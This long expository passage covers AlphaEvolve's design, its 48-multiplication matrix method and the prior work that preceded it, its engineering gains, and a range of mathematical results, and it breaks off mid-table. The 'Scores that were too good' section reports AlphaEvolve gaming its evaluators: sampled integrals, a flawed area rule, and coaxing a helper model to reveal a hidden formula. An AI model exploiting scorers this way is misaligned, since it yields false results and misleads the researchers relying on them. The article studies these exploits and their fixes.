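FunSearch rewrote a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can edit all the parts of a program that the user has marked, up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. Davis doubted the claim about languages in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) because he found no experiment outside Python. But one of the examples in *AlphaEvolve* is an edit to a chip design in Verilog, a hardware language.

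AlphaEvolve also uses stronger models than FunSearch did. The fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies most of the candidates, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplies better ones. The prompts can hold more too, including a description of the problem, equations, research papers and the scores of earlier programs. They can also include instructions that a language model wrote, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database.

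An evaluator can return several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that this often helps even when only one score matters. They suggest that programs that do well by different measures tend to work differently, so including them in the prompts gives the model more varied examples.

AlphaEvolve gives each new program a small or easy test first, and only programs that do well go on to harder ones. FunSearch needed an evaluation that took at most 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 compute-hours on a single candidate, spread over many machines. It also needs thousands of samples from the model where FunSearch needed millions, which Davis found the most surprising improvement. The search can still take a lot of computation, since a thousand evaluations of 100 hours each would take 100,000 compute-hours.

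The program database combines FunSearch's islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates by chosen features and keeps the best of each kind. A program with a mediocre score can survive if it differs enough from the top-scoring ones, and a later prompt may include it as a starting point.

### One candidate in the loop

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains an image classifier. The user marks the code that defines the network and its training settings, and supplies a function that trains the network and returns its scores. AlphaEvolve then builds a prompt from a parent program and other programs drawn from the database as inspiration. The parent classifies 86.2% of the images correctly, and an earlier program classifies 79.6% correctly.

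The model outputs a short explanation and two edits. According to the explanation, a network with only three residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them) is too small, so the first edit increases the number to six. To keep the larger network from overfitting, the second replaces the training algorithm, Adam, with AdamW, a variant that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Each edit gives the exact lines to remove and their replacements. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, then scores and stores the new program much as FunSearch did.

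### Multiplication as a sum of terms

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries of the product C. Strassen's method takes seven:

- m1 = a11 (b12 − b22)
- m2 = (a11 + a12) b22
- m3 = (a21 + a22) b11
- m4 = a22 (b21 − b11)
- m5 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
- m6 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)
- m7 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)

Additions and subtractions then give the entries of C. For example, c12 = m1 + m2, because m1 + m2 = a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22 = a11·b12 + a12·b22. The other entries are c11 = m4 + m5 + m6 − m2, c21 = m3 + m4 and c22 = m1 + m5 + m7 − m3.

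Each product consists of a weighted sum of entries of A times a weighted sum of entries of B, and a third set of weights gives its contribution to each entry of C. If u_r, v_r and w_r are the three lists of weights for product r, a method with R products is correct exactly when

Σ u_r(i,j) · v_r(k,l) · w_r(p,q) = 1 if j = k, p = i and q = l, and 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over all R products and the equation holds for every choice of one entry each from A, B and C. These are the Brent equations. For 4 × 4 matrices there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 of them, and 64 have a 1 on the right-hand side.

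The right-hand sides form a three-dimensional array of numbers, the matrix multiplication tensor T. A single product contributes an array whose entry at each position is a product of three weights, which mathematicians call a rank-one term and write u ⊗ v ⊗ w. The equations then become

T = u_1 ⊗ v_1 ⊗ w_1 + … + u_R ⊗ v_R ⊗ w_R

so a method with fewer multiplications is a decomposition of T into fewer terms. The smallest possible R is the rank of T.

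Strassen's formulas also work when the entries are matrices, because they never swap the order of an entry of A and an entry of B. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two such matrices with seven block products, each of which takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49.

### How AlphaEvolve found 48

A decomposition with 48 terms has 48 × 3 × 16 = 2,304 coefficients. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard numerical optimiser that searches for these coefficients. It starts from random values, adds up the terms and measures how far the sum is from T, then adjusts every coefficient slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. AlphaEvolve's task was to rewrite this optimiser, so no language model wrote the coefficients directly.

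The evaluator ran each rewritten optimiser on a selection of matrix sizes from several random starting points. The score combined the lowest number of terms the optimiser reached for each size with the share of starting points that reached that number. The share matters because the number of terms changes only by whole numbers. An optimiser that reaches 49 from more starting points than before gets a better score, even if it has not found 48.

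In the white paper's example, 15 successive changes made the simple optimiser much more elaborate. The new program adds random noise to the coefficients and gradually reduces that noise. It occasionally replaces coefficients with random values, limits large ones, and varies the strictness of the limit in cycles. It also penalises coefficients that are far from a whole or half number. The penalty's weight starts at zero and rises during the run, so the optimiser can first get near a solution and then move towards simple values.

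Simple values are necessary because a near-solution is not a valid method. For some tensors, sums with too few terms can get arbitrarily close to the target without equalling it. The evaluator therefore rounds every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number, so 0.4997 becomes 0.5. A program can then check the rounded values in all 4,096 equations using exact arithmetic. If every equation holds, the method is proven correct. Novikov and colleagues published the decompositions, so anyone can repeat the check.

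AlphaEvolve reported improvements for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication. In the table, 3 × 4 × 7 means a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix, and the "before" columns give the lowest previously known number of multiplications, according to the white paper.

| Size | Before | AlphaEvolve | Size | Before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 4 × 5 | 33 | 32 | 3 × 5 × 6 | 70 | 68 |
| 2 × 4 × 7 | 46 | 45 | 3 × 5 × 7 | 82 | 80 |
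| 2 × 4 × 8 | 52 | 51 | 4 × 4 × 4 | 49 | 48 |
| 2 × 5 × 6 | 48 | 47 | 4 × 4 × 5 | 62 | 61 |
| 3 × 4 × 6 | 56 | 54 | 4 × 4 × 7 | 87 | 85 |
| 3 × 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 | 4 × 4 × 8 | 98 | 96 |
| 3 × 4 × 8 | 75 | 74 | 4 × 5 × 6 | 93 | 90 |

The result of 96 multiplications follows from the result of 48, because a 4 × 8 matrix is two 4 × 4 matrices side by side and the 48-multiplication method can be used twice. For 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the known values of 23 and 93. Most of the improvements, including the 48, came from the simple starting program, but for some sizes the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to it.

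### Which parts of the system mattered

Novikov and colleagues repeated the matrix search with one component missing at a time, running each version three times:

- no evolution, so that every prompt contained the initial program
- no description of the problem in the prompt
- no evolved instructions in the prompt
- only the optimiser's error measure open to editing, instead of the whole program
- only a small language model

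Every version did clearly worse than the complete system. Removing evolution or the problem description also worsened results on a second problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

The white paper shows these results as curves of a combined score over all the matrix sizes, so they don't show whether, for example, a small model would still have found the 48-multiplication algorithm. Unlike the FunSearch team's tests, these tests also don't include a comparison with random edits, so they don't show how much of the success depends on using a language model.

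The model's knowledge seems to matter more in AlphaEvolve than it did in FunSearch, where a larger model brought no benefit. For matrix multiplication, that knowledge appears to be mostly about numerical optimisation. Noise, weight decay and gradually changing penalties are standard techniques, and a good engineer might have tried any of them. AlphaEvolve combined many of them and tested more combinations than most people would have the patience to try.

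### Earlier methods with 48 or fewer

According to the white paper, finding a method of rank below 49 had been an open problem for 56 years in every number system of characteristic 0, which includes the rational, real and complex numbers. Critics soon pointed to older methods with 48 multiplications or fewer. John May (2025), in *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, described one that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968, a year before Strassen's paper. It relies on the identity

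a1·b1 + a2·b2 = (a1 + b2)(a2 + b1) − a1·a2 − b1·b2

The last two products each involve only one of the matrices, so a program can compute them once for each row of A and each column of B, and reuse them. That takes 8 multiplications for the rows, 8 for the columns, and two for each of the 16 entries of C, or 48 in all. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970 with a method that needs division by 2, and Andreas Rosowski later removed the division.

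These methods don't decompose the tensor T. Expanding (a1 + b2)(a2 + b1) gives the product b2·a2, but the identity needs a2·b2. The two are equal for ordinary numbers but usually differ for matrices. Winograd's method therefore can't multiply blocks, so a program can't apply it recursively to larger matrices. Novikov and colleagues mention this distinction in a footnote, and their claim is sound on this point.

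AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system from 2022, had found a decomposition with 47 terms, but it holds only modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. An error such as 2·a11·b12 disappears modulo 2 but remains in ordinary arithmetic. AlphaTensor treated the search as a single-player game, which it learned to play by reinforcement learning. Each move subtracts a rank-one term from the tensor, and the aim is to reach zero in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor's weights changed in response to an automatic check and it still went beyond known results, so it is a more direct counterexample than AlphaEvolve to the strong form of the narrowing thesis. However, it was not a language model, and Davis notes that DeepMind could not extend it to other problems.

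Work by Igor Kaporin, a mathematician at the Russian Academy of Sciences, poses a more serious challenge to the claim of novelty. Kaporin (2024), in *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations*, reported a method with 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices and one with 32 for the 2 × 4 × 5 case. A journal had received another of his papers with the 48-multiplication result in March 2024, fourteen months before DeepMind's announcement. Kaporin used the symmetries of matrix multiplication to reduce the number of unknowns several-fold, then solved the equations numerically. Like AlphaEvolve's method, his uses complex coefficients, so it covers the case that AlphaEvolve claimed.

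The two results differ in how they were checked. The reference list of *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* includes a verification of the 48-multiplication method "exact up to the floating point tolerance". This means the equations held to within the computer's rounding error, which is strong evidence but not a proof. AlphaEvolve's coefficients satisfy the equations exactly. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* credits AlphaEvolve with the first rank-48 decomposition over the complex numbers and lists going below 48 as an open problem.

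That credit seems too generous, since later mathematical papers treat Kaporin's method as valid. But AlphaEvolve's method is different from Kaporin's, which became clear when mathematicians tried to remove the complex numbers from both.

### Removing the complex numbers

Davis pointed out a practical weakness in AlphaEvolve's method. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. If the matrices contain only real numbers, the method could therefore need from 50 to 144 real multiplications, depending on how many of its 48 products involve complex numbers. Strassen's method would need 49.

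Later the same month, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed this weakness in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They used the fact that AB = (AV)(V⁻¹B) for any invertible matrix V, so this change of coordinates before multiplying leaves the product the same. Similar changes are possible on the outer sides of A and B. Applying such a change to a decomposition replaces all the coefficients but keeps the number of terms.

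A matrix multiplication method can have complex coefficients in one set of coordinates and rational coefficients in another. Dumas and colleagues first showed this with a change of coordinates that introduces complex numbers into Strassen's rational method. They then studied the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's decomposition and found coordinates in which all 48 terms have rational coefficients. The resulting method works in any number system that allows division by 2. They also found a rational version of AlphaEvolve's 63-term method for multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix.

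Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, turned this search for coordinates into a general procedure. The procedure solves systems of linear equations and either finds a rational version of a complex method or proves that none exists. They recovered the rational versions of AlphaEvolve's methods and proved that Kaporin's 48-term method has no equivalent with real coefficients, so no change of coordinates can turn it into AlphaEvolve's. The number 48 was already in the literature, but AlphaEvolve's decomposition was new and led to the first of these methods that avoids complex numbers.

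| Method for 4 × 4 matrices | Multiplications | Works for | Recursive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | all numbers | yes |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | entries that commute | no |
| Strassen, 1969, applied twice | 49 | all numbers | yes |
| Waksman, 1970, and Rosowski | 46 | entries that commute | no |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | arithmetic modulo 2 | yes |
| Kaporin, 2024 | 48 | complex arithmetic | yes |
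| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | complex arithmetic | yes |
| Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | 48 | any system with division by 2 | yes |

The less famous sizes are better evidence than 4 × 4 for the strong form of the narrowing thesis. For instance, AlphaEvolve reduced 4 × 5 × 6 from 93 multiplications to 90, which beat the best earlier result listed in the white paper. That list missed Kaporin's two records, so it may have missed others, but it is probably right about most of the 14 sizes.

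### What one multiplication is worth

Saving one multiplication out of 49 matters mainly because the saving compounds when the method is applied recursively. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns can be divided into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, and each block divided again, for five levels in all. Multiplying two such matrices takes about 1.07 billion multiplications with the ordinary method, about 282 million (7^10) with Strassen's, and about 255 million (48^5) with a 48-term method.

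A method that multiplies k × k matrices with R multiplications needs about n^(log_k R) multiplications for n × n matrices. Strassen's exponent is log_2 7 ≈ 2.807, and 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices give log_4 48 ≈ 2.792. The lowest exponent any method could achieve is called ω. It is at least 2 because just writing down the answer takes about n² steps, as Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) explains.

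AlphaEvolve's exponent is far from the record. Moran and colleagues give the best proven bound as ω < 2.371339, and a 4 × 4 method would have to use 26 or fewer multiplications to beat it. The record bounds come from a long line of theoretical work on much larger constructions, and many of these methods are faster only for astronomically large matrices. Research on small sizes aims instead to find methods that might be useful for matrices of realistic size.

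The gain from AlphaEvolve's method is small, because additions also take time. May counted 1,264 additions in its decomposition before any simplification, against 318 for the equivalent form of Strassen's method. After optimisation, the rational version needs 315 additions and simple scalings at each level of recursion. Dumas and colleagues calculate that it therefore needs about 10.8 · n^2.792 operations to multiply two n × n matrices. The same formula gives about 6 · n^2.807 for the best-known variant of Strassen's method, which uses 15 additions. If every operation takes the same time, the new method is faster only for matrices with more than about 10^17 rows. A more elaborate version needs about 7 · n^2.792 operations, which lowers this threshold, but not to a practical size. May adds that ordinary matrix multiplication is usually fastest on real computers, because it makes better use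 of memory.

The new method may be more useful for its accuracy than for its speed. Computers round every intermediate result, and fast methods tend to build up larger errors than the ordinary one. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) choose different coordinates for the 48 terms. They believe the resulting method is the most accurate known among those asymptotically faster than the ordinary one. It gave smaller errors than Strassen's method in almost every test on random matrices, but Strassen's method still has the better theoretical guarantee under one common measure of input size.

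### Data centres and kernels

Davis said he lacked the information to judge AlphaEvolve's engineering results, but they impressed him more than its mathematics. The evaluator for these results measures how well a program performs but does not prove anything about the program.

One task was to assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if most of its processors are idle, so the idle capacity is stranded. For each machine, AlphaEvolve's rule takes c, the share of the free processor capacity that the job would use, and m, the share of the free memory. It scores the machine as

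−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the scheduler picks the machine with the highest score. If a job would use half of each resource, the score is −3. If it would use 80% of the free processor capacity and 20% of the free memory, the score is −5.25, so the rule prefers machines where the job uses both resources evenly. It also prefers machines with plenty of room, since a job that would use 10% of each scores −2.2.

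The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. A good score might not carry over to new cases, as with FunSearch's packing rules, so the researchers also tested the rule on more recent data that the search had not used. Google then introduced the rule across its data centres, where it recovered a measured average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. A bad rule could have wasted capacity but could not have sent a job to a machine unable to run it, because the scheduler excludes such machines before the rule ranks the rest.

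AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a low-level program for a specific chip, that multiplies large matrices during the training of Gemini. It wrote a rule for choosing the size of the pieces into which the kernel divides the matrices. The multiplication method stayed the same and didn't use the 48-term decomposition. The evaluator timed candidate rules on real chips using half of a collection of typical matrix shapes, and the researchers kept the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with one written by experts, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

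In both tasks, the system's design prevented a bad candidate from causing wrong results. There was no such protection when AlphaEvolve edited the compiled code of FlashAttention, a kernel for the central computation in language models, so an edit could have made the code faster by changing what it computed. The evaluator compared each candidate's output with the original's on random inputs, which can miss errors that occur only in rare cases. The final version ran 32% faster, and human experts then confirmed that it was correct for every possible input.

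## AlphaEvolve on dozens of open problems

The AlphaEvolve white paper reported results on more than 50 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known construction on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20%, and fell short on about 5%. These rates don't apply to open problems in general, because the researchers chose the problems and each one requires finding an object that a program can score.

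*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, November 2025) follows up the white paper with more problems and a detailed account of the failures. It covers 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and reports that AlphaEvolve found the best known solution in most cases and a better one in several. About a third of the 67 entries contain an improvement, on a generous count that requires only one improved case per problem. Some of these improvements come from the white paper, because the two sets of problems overlap.

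| Problem | Best result by others | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Points in a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle (more is better) | 110 | 112 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (less is better) | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Length of a ±1 sequence with discrepancy 2 (more is better) | 1,160 | 380 |
| Chance that twice one random draw exceeds the sum of three others (more is better) | 0.4007 | 0.389 |

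The discrepancy problem was one of AlphaEvolve's clearest failures. The task is to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running totals of every second term, every third term and so on never go above 2 or below −2. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached about 200 terms without help and 380 after the researchers advised it to try sequences with a multiplicative pattern.

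Many of the cases where AlphaEvolve matched a known answer are weak evidence of how well it searches. The bell curve is the extreme case of the Hausdorff–Young inequality, a classical result, and AlphaEvolve proposed it at once or within two steps. Georgiev and colleagues think the language model recognised the inequality. That answer is proven optimal, so no search could have beaten it. In other cases AlphaEvolve looked for a counterexample to a famous conjecture and found none, as expected if the conjecture is true.

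The improvements also vary in size. In a problem about sums of random variables, AlphaEvolve raised one lower bound only in the eighth decimal place and a related bound from 1.612 to 1.668.

### Searching for an object and searching for a rule

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In search mode, the goal is to find one good object, such as a packing of 11 cubes. As in the matrix search, AlphaEvolve evolves search procedures, each with a fixed running time, such as 100 seconds. A call to a language model is slow and takes a lot of compute, but the program it writes can test millions of candidates with little compute.

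A new program usually starts from the best object found so far, and its score depends on how much it improves that object. Programs that explore widely do well early in a run, while programs that make fine adjustments do better later. The final object often comes from a chain of different programs, so one can't learn how to build it from any single program.

In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve searches for a program that solves the problem for every size n. The evaluator runs each program on many sizes and averages the scores. The prompt includes the model's own solutions for small n, where brute force works, and encourages it to extend the pattern. Showing only small cases worked better than showing many cases, apparently because it pushed the model towards simpler rules.

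A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how much such a rule depends on what the evaluator tests. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid so that each row and column has exactly one uncovered square. An easy construction takes 2n − 2 tiles. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, which is 45 tiles instead of 70 for n = 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that reach this minimum for all perfect squares, but one such program gave erratic results for other n. The prompt had asked for a construction for all n, but the evaluator had tested only perfect squares.

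*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) mistakenly lists this tiling among AlphaEvolve's improvements on known constructions. The optimum was already known, and AlphaEvolve only rediscovered it.

### From a pattern to a proof

Generalizer mode produced a new result on Kakeya sets. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains at least one complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible. The points come from a grid like the one in the cap set problem, with the same wrap-around arithmetic but a prime number p in place of 3. A line is the p points reached by starting at any point and repeatedly adding the same step.

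In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction for all primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. Most of the set consists of the points (x, y, z) for which both

y + z + x² − 1/4 and y − z + x² − 1/4

are squares in this arithmetic. (Here 1/4 means the number that gives 1 when multiplied by 4.)

It is possible to check by hand that this works. A line in the direction (1, a, b) consists of the points (t, at + c, bt + d), where t runs from 0 to p − 1 and c and d fix the line's position. Along this line, the two expressions become

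t² + (a + b)t + c + d − 1/4 and t² + (a − b)t + c − d − 1/4.

When v = u²/4, the expression t² + ut + v equals (t + u/2)², which is a square for every t. Choosing c = (a² + b² + 1)/4 and d = ab/2 makes both expressions squares for every t, so the set contains the whole line. The remaining directions have first coordinate 0, and AlphaEvolve's program covers them by adding some points in the plane x = 0.

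About half of all numbers are squares in this arithmetic, so the two conditions keep about a quarter of the grid. The set has exactly p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points.

AlphaEvolve's evaluator could measure the set's size only for particular primes. To get a result for infinitely many primes, Georgiev and colleagues gave the program to Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, and asked for a formula for the size and a proof. They compared such formulas with the measured sizes for several primes. For one construction, AlphaProof then formalized Deep Think's proof in Lean.

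The theorem is a small advance, since the best earlier bound had the same first two terms and an unspecified third term that grows no faster than p. The four-dimensional construction was very close to one in an existing paper. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, though the underlying model may have been trained on it. Deep Think's proof for four dimensions used elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it themselves.

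In another case, the search exposed a mistake by the mathematicians. They were studying polynomials whose roots add up to zero, and comparing the roots with the critical points, where the derivative is zero. They took the sum of the fourth powers of the critical points' absolute values, divided it by the same sum for the roots, and asked how large this ratio could be. They believed the maximum for polynomials of degree 5 was 3/5, but when they asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would confirm this, it found none with a ratio above 19/35, or about 0.543.

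The polynomial with roots 3, 3, −2, −2 and −2 reaches this value. Its critical points are 3, −2, −2 and 1, so the ratio is (81 + 16 + 16 + 1)/(81 + 81 + 16 + 16 + 16) = 114/210 = 19/35. The researchers had overlooked that the case that would give 3/5 is impossible when the roots sum to zero. They published the corrected inequality as a conjecture for all odd degrees from 5 up, along with a related conjecture for all degrees from 4 up. Another mathematician later proved both.

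### Ramsey numbers

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest n for which every graph with n vertices contains r vertices that are all joined to each other (a clique) or s vertices of which no two are joined (an independent set). For example, R(3, 3) = 6. Any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers, but five people sitting in a circle, each knowing only their two neighbours, include neither.

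One graph is enough to prove a lower bound on a Ramsey number. A graph with 60 vertices that has no clique of size 3 and no independent set of size 13 proves that R(3, 13) is at least 61. A program can check such a graph exactly, using only whole numbers. There are about 5 trillion ways to choose 13 of the 60 vertices, but a good algorithm doesn't have to check each one.

Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to improve nine lower bounds.

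| Ramsey number | Previous bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| R(3, 13) | 60 | 61 |
| R(3, 18) | 99 | 100 |
| R(4, 13) | 138 | 139 |
| R(4, 14) | 147 | 148 |
| R(4, 15) | 158 | 159 |
| R(4, 16) | 170 | 174 |
| R(4, 18) | 205 | 209 |
| R(4, 19) | 213 | 219 |
| R(4, 20) | 234 | 237 |

They also matched the best known bound for 26 other Ramsey numbers, including all whose exact values are known. For R(3, 3) and R(3, 4), the language model reproduced the graphs from memory. The paper's table of results has gaps, for example at R(3, 12) and R(4, 11), so it doesn't give a success rate.

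AlphaEvolve started from a program that returned an empty graph. Each evolved program had to return two graphs, a main one and a larger "prospect". If the main graph contained a forbidden clique or independent set, the program scored −1. Otherwise it scored the main graph's number of vertices, doubled if the graph matched the record size and quadrupled if it was larger. The record graph for the Ramsey number R(3, 13) had 59 vertices, so a valid graph with 58 vertices scored 58, one with 59 scored 118 and one with 60 scored 240.

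The prospect could break the rules, and it earned a bonus of up to half a point for having few violations. The bonus was

½ · max(0, 1 − violations / E)

where E is the number of violations expected in a random graph of the same size. For a prospect with 61 vertices, E is about 4,500, so a graph with 45 violations earned 0.495. Like the share of successful starting points in the matrix search, this bonus separates programs that are stuck at the same whole number.

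The program that improved the lower bound on R(3, 13) starts by arranging vertices in a circle and joining two of them whenever the difference between their positions belongs to a chosen set. It tries random sets and keeps the largest valid graph. Then it adds one vertex at a time. Each new vertex must be joined to at least one member of every independent set of size 12, or it would extend that set to 13. But no two of its neighbours may be joined, because they would form a triangle with it.

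The program generates several candidate neighbourhoods and tests each with a short burst of simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time. It then gives the best candidate a longer run, in which it counts triangles and independent sets of size 13 and tries to bring both counts to zero. If triangles dominate, it raises their penalty.

Seven of the nine record-setting programs start from circular arrangements like this one. The other two, for R(4, 13) and R(4, 15), start from algebraic graphs, such as Paley graphs, which join two numbers when their difference is a square in the wrap-around arithmetic used for Kakeya sets. Mathematicians have long used both kinds of starting point. For R(4, 13), AlphaEvolve's program starts from the same structure as the search behind the previous record but improves the graph in a different way. For R(4, 10), where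 AlphaEvolve only matched the record, Nagda and colleagues believe the search strategy is new.

An evolved program that worked for one Ramsey number generally failed on the others, even with plenty of time, but people could reuse the scoring scheme and the loop that generated the programs. Previous records had come from many separate searches that experts designed by hand, some of which were never published.

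### Complexity theory

The same three researchers had already applied AlphaEvolve to complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025). Part of the paper concerns random graphs in which every vertex has the same number of edges. They studied how low an upper bound a fast algorithm can prove on the maximum number of edges that can run between two groups when the vertices of such a graph are divided.

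Ramanujan graphs are regular graphs that resemble random ones, as measured by the eigenvalues of a matrix describing the graph. If a Ramanujan graph can be divided into two groups with an unusually large share of its edges between them, then, assuming an unproven conjecture, no fast algorithm can prove that random graphs lack such a division. AlphaEvolve found a Ramanujan graph with four edges per vertex in which 113 of every 124 edges, or about 91%, run between the two groups. It also found graphs with large independent sets, containing 17/36 of the vertices when each vertex has three edges and 74/163 when each has four.

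These searches needed large graphs because the fractions a small graph can reach are too coarse. Any valid division or independent set proves a lower bound, so the evaluator could use a quickly computed score instead of finding the best division or the largest set, which can take exponential time.

For other results in this work, checking one candidate was slow, so the researchers also used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the evaluator to run faster. Because a faster evaluator may gain its speed by skipping part of the check, they rechecked the final objects with the slower, exact evaluator.

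### Scores that were too good

Georgiev and colleagues describe several evaluator exploits. The first occurred in the project's first problem, which asks for a function that makes a certain integral large. The evaluator approximated the integral by sampling the function at a limited number of points, and AlphaEvolve kept finding extremely irregular functions whose sampled values gave impossibly high scores. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with a fixed step width, a restriction that worked well on similar problems. A program can integrate these functions without missing anything between sample points.

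In a second case, the arithmetic was correct but the scoring rule was wrong. The problem is to find the lowest possible share of triangles in a graph with a given share of edges. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each giving one point on a chart of triangle share against edge share. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and gave higher scores for a smaller area under them.

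The true minimum is a curve with a series of arches. A straight line between the feet of an arch passes below it, through combinations that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points to exploit this and got an area smaller than the true minimum. The researchers noticed because the exact curve was already known, but on an open problem they might have mistaken the result for a discovery.

They fixed the rule with a simple inequality. When the share of edges rises, the lowest possible share of triangles cannot fall, and it rises by at most three times as much. The new evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and measured the area below all these lines. That area is never smaller than the true one, so a good score is always a valid bound. With this rule, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

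A third exploit, which needed no mathematics, appeared in a game where AlphaEvolve had to write a program that guesses a hidden function. The program could pay to ask simple questions of a cheap language model that knew the function. The best programs phrased their questions so that the model repeated the formula in its answer. The researchers stopped this by limiting the answers to "yes" and "no", but many answers were wrong, and the resulting program was less reliable than they had hoped.

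Rounding errors need a different remedy, because computers normally store numbers to about 16 digits and a search that tries millions of candidates can find the few where the error improves the score. For one problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, the researchers wrote a fast evaluator that uses ordinary arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one that uses exact fractions. For a problem about points and lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes, so that a program could decide exactly whether a point lies on a line. This excluded some configurations that require other coordinates or slopes.

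A three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem asks for the largest object that fits around the corners of a corridor. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so the researchers divided the object into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, below their estimate of 1.84 but above the 1.77 of the best earlier design.

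Some numbers in the study lack this guarantee. Some of the new point arrangements on a sphere satisfy the required equations only to within a tiny error, and Georgiev and colleagues call them candidates rather than proofs.

### Records that did not last

Several of AlphaEvolve's records were beaten within months. One was a lower bound on an exponent that measures how much larger the set of differences between numbers can be than the set of their sums. The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 1.1447. AlphaEvolve raised it to 1.1479 and then, with a set of 54,265 integers, to 1.1584. After the white paper appeared, mathematicians raised it to 1.17305 and then 1.17308 with methods close to those behind the original record. Their combined gain was about the same size as AlphaEvolve's.

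In a problem about how closely the convolution of a function with itself can resemble a flat block, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Two researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient methods, a conventional form of numerical optimisation that follows the slope of the score. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it produced programs that combined gradient methods with some extra tricks and reached 0.961 with a step function of 50,000 pieces.

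People later improved some of AlphaEvolve's results. It found better ways to pack 11 and 12 hexagons into a larger hexagon, and a reader refined the packings after seeing that the arrangement was not fully symmetric. In a problem about splitting factorials into large factors, AlphaEvolve found the best value in some cases and came close in others, and a method based on integer programming soon gave the exact answers.

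Conventional methods did not always match AlphaEvolve's results. For a related convolution problem, AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound from 1.5099 to 1.5032. Damek Davis tried a range of standard optimisation methods and could not improve on it.

Earlier work had already surpassed one of the white paper's improvements. AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 in an uncertainty principle, which limits how concentrated a function and its Fourier transform can both be. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the earlier work had reached 0.3283, and an unpublished result stood at 0.3102. With a better formulation, AlphaEvolve later reached 0.3216, still above the unpublished result. As with Kaporin's matrix multiplication methods, an evaluator can confirm a value but not whether someone else has already found a better one.

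### Simple sampling against evolution

If people and ordinary optimisers can often match AlphaEvolve's results, its evolutionary search may matter less than it seems. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* with two much simpler methods. The first sends the same prompt to a language model many times and keeps the best program. The second works in rounds. After each round, it randomly selects programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores, and adds them to the next prompt.

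The evaluation used nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper, with a budget of $20 per problem. AlphaEvolve is not public, so the main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind. All methods used Gemini 2.5 models. The table shows six of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's published values for reference.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sampling in rounds |
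|---|---|---|---|---|
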